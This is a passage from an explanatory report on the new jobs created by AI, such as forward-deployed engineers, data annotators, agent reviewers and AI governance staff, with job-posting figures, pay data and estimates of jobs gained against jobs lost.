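A forward-deployed engineer is a software engineer who works inside a customer's business and builds systems there. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) quotes an advertisement by the software company Palantir, which describes a day that might include discussing a system's design with other engineers, organising very large amounts of data, coding a web app and talking to the customer's executives. At Ruth's wholesaler, this engineer might connect the agent to the warehouse records so that it could finally match invoices to deliveries.

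Indeed had 643 advertisements for forward deployed engineers in April 2025 and 5,330 a year later, according to Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). Lightcast's figures, which Fore reports, show that advertisements for these engineers rose by more than 1,000 per cent between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while technology advertisements as a whole rose by 13 per cent. The median advertised salary was more than $188,000, against about $145,000 for other software engineers. Growth is fast because the starting number was small. Even if all 5,330 advertisements led to a hire, they would fill about 1 per cent of the gap of 500,000 coding jobs that Crane and Soto estimated.

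AI companies are hiring people to help customers adopt AI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that such roles rose from 5 to 11 per cent of open positions at Anthropic in the year to March 2026, and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson caution that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

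LinkedIn says these jobs did not exist five years ago, but Orosz (2025) reports in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* that Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016. AI has spread an existing job from one company to a whole industry. That still creates work, but it is weak evidence that AI creates new occupations.

AI engineers build, test and update products that use AI models, usually for their own employer. LinkedIn counted 75,000 American advertisements for them between 2023 and 2025, out of 639,000 for AI-related jobs, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. Many of these engineers are probably software developers with a new title. Fortune (2026) reports that advertisements for developers are growing again and that more than 47 per cent of those on Indeed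 mention AI. Hatton and Lowney found 86,000 advertisements in 2025 that asked for skills with AI agents, mostly for engineers to build them. The median salary for these jobs was $153,000, compared with $125,000 for computing jobs in general.

A better model would do more of the coding in both jobs. It could also work out how to connect two systems, but somebody at the customer would still have to grant access and explain unwritten procedures. So far, better models seem to have increased demand for these engineers, since the AI companies' share of adoption roles rose during a year of rapid progress. But much of the work is installation. Once the wholesaler's agent can read the warehouse records, maintaining the connection takes far less time than building it, so hiring could fall after most large companies have installed their agents.

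### Teaching and grading models

Data annotators label examples and check answers. Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn’s Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026* describes the job as entry-level and lists copywriting and content production among its skills. Experts in law, medicine and finance do a more demanding version of this work. They write practice tasks based on their own jobs, write marking schemes and judge the model's output, as professionals did when they compared files for GDPval.

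LinkedIn counts 774,000 new annotator jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025, more than any other kind of AI job. Their median advertised pay in the United States is $51,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). The median offered to a "member of technical staff", who combines research and engineering at an AI company, is $223,000. An average across all AI jobs is therefore a poor guide to either the most numerous titles or the fastest-growing ones.

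Contractors do almost all of the expert work, so it is missing from payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang, whose employer supplies such experts, cite a New York Times report that one company pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, so many must work part-time. If the company paid that amount every day, it would spend about $1.5 billion a year, enough for roughly 21,000 full-time jobs at average American pay. Most AI companies buy this work from outside suppliers, although Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for it at xAI.

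Teaching AI models is new work for lawyers and doctors, who use their existing expertise to help AI companies. It does worst on the test because once a model drafts leases well, for example, nobody has to pay a lawyer to teach it. The work continues only while AI companies find harder tasks to teach, and Aggarwal and colleagues showed that agents already build some practice tasks themselves. Annotators who label simple examples are probably at greater risk than specialists who can tell why a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

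### Directing and checking agents

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) list seventeen kinds of job that they expect AI agents to create, based on companies' use of agents and on job advertisements. Several involve monitoring agents. A monitor might notice that the credit scores an agent produces have drifted because a data supplier changed its format, or that a legal agent has invented a case. A workflow designer decides who reviews an agent's output, where difficult cases go and what staff do when the agent is offline.

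Early in 2026, Indeed listed about 1,500 American positions for an "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for an "AI Workflow Designer". These numbers are very small, and Gupta and Kumar give no pay for either title. Most checking happens inside existing jobs, like Ruth's four hours a week on the invoices. Gupta and Kumar give the example of a senior paralegal whose job changed without anyone else being hired. She used to spend 70 per cent of her time reviewing documents, and now spends 70 per cent directing an agent and the rest on decisions that it can't make.

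A better model needs less checking for each result. If Ruth could check the invoices in one hour instead of four, the wholesaler would need four times as many invoices to keep her equally busy. Nadella expects people to move on to the cases that agents can't settle, and a company that gives agents more kinds of work will have more such cases. But Gupta and Kumar begin their paper with an imagined office in which one reviewer handles the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent replaced one bookkeeper, the office would gain one checking job for every fifty bookkeeping jobs lost.

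### Answering for the results

When an AI agent refuses a loan or decides which patient a doctor sees first, someone has to show that the decision was lawful and answer for it if it was not. Gupta and Kumar list job titles for this work such as "AI Compliance Officer" and "Algorithmic Accountability Manager". People in these jobs check systems against the rules, document how the systems reach decisions and investigate failures. Security specialists also have more work because unsupervised agents introduce many weaknesses into code.

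Median pay for AI governance roles exceeds $150,000, according to a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which Gupta and Kumar cite. In the same survey, 98.5 per cent of organisations said they needed more such staff, but the association represents people who do this kind of work, and organisations that say they need staff may not hire them. The number of these roles grew by 17 per cent, according to a summary of Stanford's AI Index by Rework, a software company. The number of forward-deployed engineers grew much faster.

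PYMNTS lists AI safety, evaluation and model governance among the occupations created by modern AI. But compliance officers and auditors have long done similar work on other systems, so many of the people hired are probably adding a speciality to an existing profession.

Jobs in which a person takes responsibility for the work are the most likely to last as models improve. A more accurate model leaves fewer failures to investigate, but it doesn't change a law that requires a named person to approve the result, or a customer's wish to have someone to sue. Governments could still change the law. Requiring a person also doesn't guarantee many jobs, since an accountant who only has to judge and sign can cover the work of several.

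### Specialists who build their own software

The economist Jason Furman built a website of economic data in his spare time without changing professions. A lawyer might build a tool that compares leases, and an accounts clerk might build one that flags unusual invoices. These people find a problem in their own work, describe it to an AI agent, test the result against cases they know and keep the tool up to date.

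Counts of job advertisements don't measure this group, because its members keep their old job titles. Hatton and Lowney estimate that existing occupations account for 93 per cent of the demand for AI skills. Ashby, which makes recruitment software, finds that about a third of its customers' descriptions of business jobs filled in 2026 mention AI, though few of the titles do. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, cites an earlier OpenAI finding that 43.5 per cent of ChatGPT messages involving occupation-specific tasks concern a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's. These messages include requests for legal or design help as well as for building software, so the figure shows that people are taking on tasks from other occupations, but not how many have become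 builders.

Workers with AI skills earned 56 per cent more than their peers in 2025, according to a PwC study that Gupta and Kumar cite. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the workers, such as talent or the kind of employer they choose.

As models improve, more people can build software, so the skill earns less. A specialist's knowledge of leases or invoices keeps its value for longer, because somebody has to notice which tool is worth having and whether it works. Building software with these models may make many jobs more productive, as email did, rather than become a separate job, as social media management did.

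### New jobs and jobs at risk

Esposito and Zhang cite figures from the data company Revelio Labs showing that the number of people in AI-related roles grew by 19 per cent between November 2022 and August 2026, against 3 per cent for all other roles. If the number of AI developers grew at the same rate to reach Rathinam and Kinoshita's figure of 519,000, it rose by about 83,000, or some 1,800 a month. Goldman's economists put the net job loss in the industries affected by AI at about 11,000 a month. The two figures use different definitions, and Goldman's already subtracts some new jobs, so the comparison shows only that AI development is too small to make up for such losses by itself.

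New AI engineering jobs can't be counted as offsetting the slowdown in coding jobs either, because Crane and Soto's count of coders should already include them. The gap of 500,000 remains even with those jobs included.

Counting AI job titles also misses jobs that AI creates elsewhere. LinkedIn estimates that data centres added more than 600,000 net jobs worldwide in a year, with technicians the largest group. Not all of these jobs are due to AI, and Ruth may not live near a data centre.

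Esposito and Zhang's net reinstatement ratio, which divides new paid hours by automated ones, is a better way to compare gains with losses because it doesn't depend on job titles. At the wholesaler, the new tasks take 80 hours a week and AI saved 120, so the ratio is 80 ÷ 120, or about 0.67.

For a whole economy, the result depends heavily on how you count the lost work, as their two figures for 1990 to 2018 showed. They have no ratio for AI yet. A reliable one would have to include contractors' hours and the hours of clerks whom companies never hired, which payroll records don't contain.

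Gupta and Kumar estimate how many jobs AI could replace in the San Francisco Bay Area. They start with about 580,000 workers in office, financial and legal occupations that score above a threshold for exposure to AI agents, and assume that 10, 20 or 30 per cent of them lose their roles within three years of their occupation crossing that threshold.

| Workers who lose their roles | Jobs lost | New jobs |
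|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58,000 | 29,000–46,000 |
| 20% | 116,000 | 58,000–93,000 |
| 30% | 174,000 | 87,000–139,000 |

Gupta and Kumar calculated the last column by multiplying the jobs lost by 0.5 and 0.8. They say they adopted this range as "a plausible bound" because new tasks had partly offset displacement in the past. The replacement rate of 50 to 80 per cent is therefore an assumption, not evidence that most of the jobs will come back.

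Historical estimates don't clearly support Gupta and Kumar's range either. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that reinstatement made up for about 98 per cent of displacement between 1947 and 1987 and 50 per cent in the following three decades. The later figure matches Gupta and Kumar's lower bound, but nothing in the estimates supports their upper bound of 80 per cent. If checking agents were the only new work in their imagined bookkeeping office, it would make up for 2 per cent of displacement.

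Job losses are just as uncertain. Gupta and Kumar found no relationship between their exposure scores and changes in employment between 2023 and 2024. Employment in their more exposed industries fell behind health care in 2025, but other factors also affect employment.

### Who gets hired

Most of the well-paid new jobs go to people who were already doing well. Applicants with at least a bachelor's degree get 91 per cent of AI jobs and more than 95 per cent of the best-paid ones, according to LinkedIn figures reported by CIO Dive. In 2025 women made up 26 per cent of new hires in American AI jobs, compared with half in other jobs. Data annotators, the worst-paid group, were the only one split about evenly between men and women. The typical AI job advertisement offers about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs, according to FOX 5 NY's *AI jobs are booming and paying more*.

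LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, which uses the company's own collection of job advertisements, finds that total advertisements have stayed steady since 2022 while entry-level ones have fallen by 70 per cent. It says that the growing roles, such as forward-deployed engineer, require senior skills and are "not a landing spot for entry-level workers." LinkedIn's January report, by contrast, finds that hiring for entry-level roles has followed the same path as hiring for experienced ones. LinkedIn counts people who add a new employer to their profile, so a beginner hired for a job advertised as needing experience would appear in its data as an entry-level hire, while LinkUp would record no entry-level advertisement.

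Some young people are getting the new AI jobs. "AI engineer" has been the fastest-growing title among entry-level workers on LinkedIn for two years running, according to CBS News. But LinkedIn found that American entry-level hiring overall was 6 per cent lower in the three months to February 2026 than a year earlier. Graduates who hoped to start with work such as checking invoices have fewer choices than before, though those who can build AI agents may have more.

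Employers are also asking more of beginners. According to American data from PwC, 52 per cent of the newly required skills in entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI are ones that employers used to expect of senior staff, such as strategic decision-making, compared with 7 per cent in the least exposed entry-level jobs. The number of jobs that have changed in this way has grown by 35 per cent, while the number of highly exposed entry-level jobs worldwide has stopped growing. Such skills usually come from experience, so the beginners who qualify may be those who had internships or family connections.

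Gupta and Kumar are more optimistic about experienced office workers. They argue that most of the new jobs require knowledge of a field rather than programming, so a former paralegal who can spot a false clause is a better candidate than someone who has just finished a coding course. That would suit Ruth, who knows which customers' invoices are usually wrong. Job advertisements don't yet support this, since six of the ten occupations that most often ask for skills with agents are technical. The work they describe may be spreading inside existing jobs, which helps paralegals who are still employed but not those looking for work.

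### Freelancers and new combinations of tasks

Freelance markets can show changes early because a client can buy a new combination of tasks without creating a job. Chin, Kala and colleagues sorted the work in Upwork advertisements into more than 400 standard tasks and compared projects that involve AI with others in the same category and month.

| Measure | AI-related projects compared with others |
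|---|---|
| Budget for a fixed-price project | 52% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | 41% higher |
| Advertised hourly rate | about 1.5% higher |

A contract with 41 per cent more hours at a 1.5 per cent higher rate is worth about 43 per cent more, almost entirely because the freelancer works longer. The clients seem to be buying bigger projects rather than scarcer skills. By contrast, Autor and his colleagues found that the newest job titles linked to technology paid 9.6 per cent more than similar work, though their figures cover mainly employees.

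AI-related projects also combine tasks in unusual ways. Of the pairs of tasks in AI-related projects, 8.4 per cent had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4 per cent in other projects. For example, a client might want someone to generate video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics. In almost all of the rare pairs, each task had been common on its own. This supports Korinek and Suh's point that new jobs recombine old steps, but for now clients still pay people to combine them.

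A video editor who learns to use AI can offer such a package more easily than a writer can. Over two years, advertisements for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of all Upwork advertisements, while video and animation's share of the market grew by about a third. Chin and colleagues compared 63 categories of work. In 43 of them, the category lost share if people often use ChatGPT for that work, or gained share if they seldom do. The other 20 went the opposite way, so direct use of AI explains only part of the change.

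The study describes what clients ask for and does not follow the writers who lost work. It also comes from two companies that benefit if AI creates freelance work, and its data on combinations of tasks end in 2025, before agents were widely used outside programming. It cites two other studies that do look at freelancers. One found that employment and earnings fell in the categories most exposed to generative AI. The other found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts, but that expertise specific to the old field could hold them back. Copywriters can move into data annotation, which uses some of the same skills, but by the test for new jobs, that work may be only temporary.
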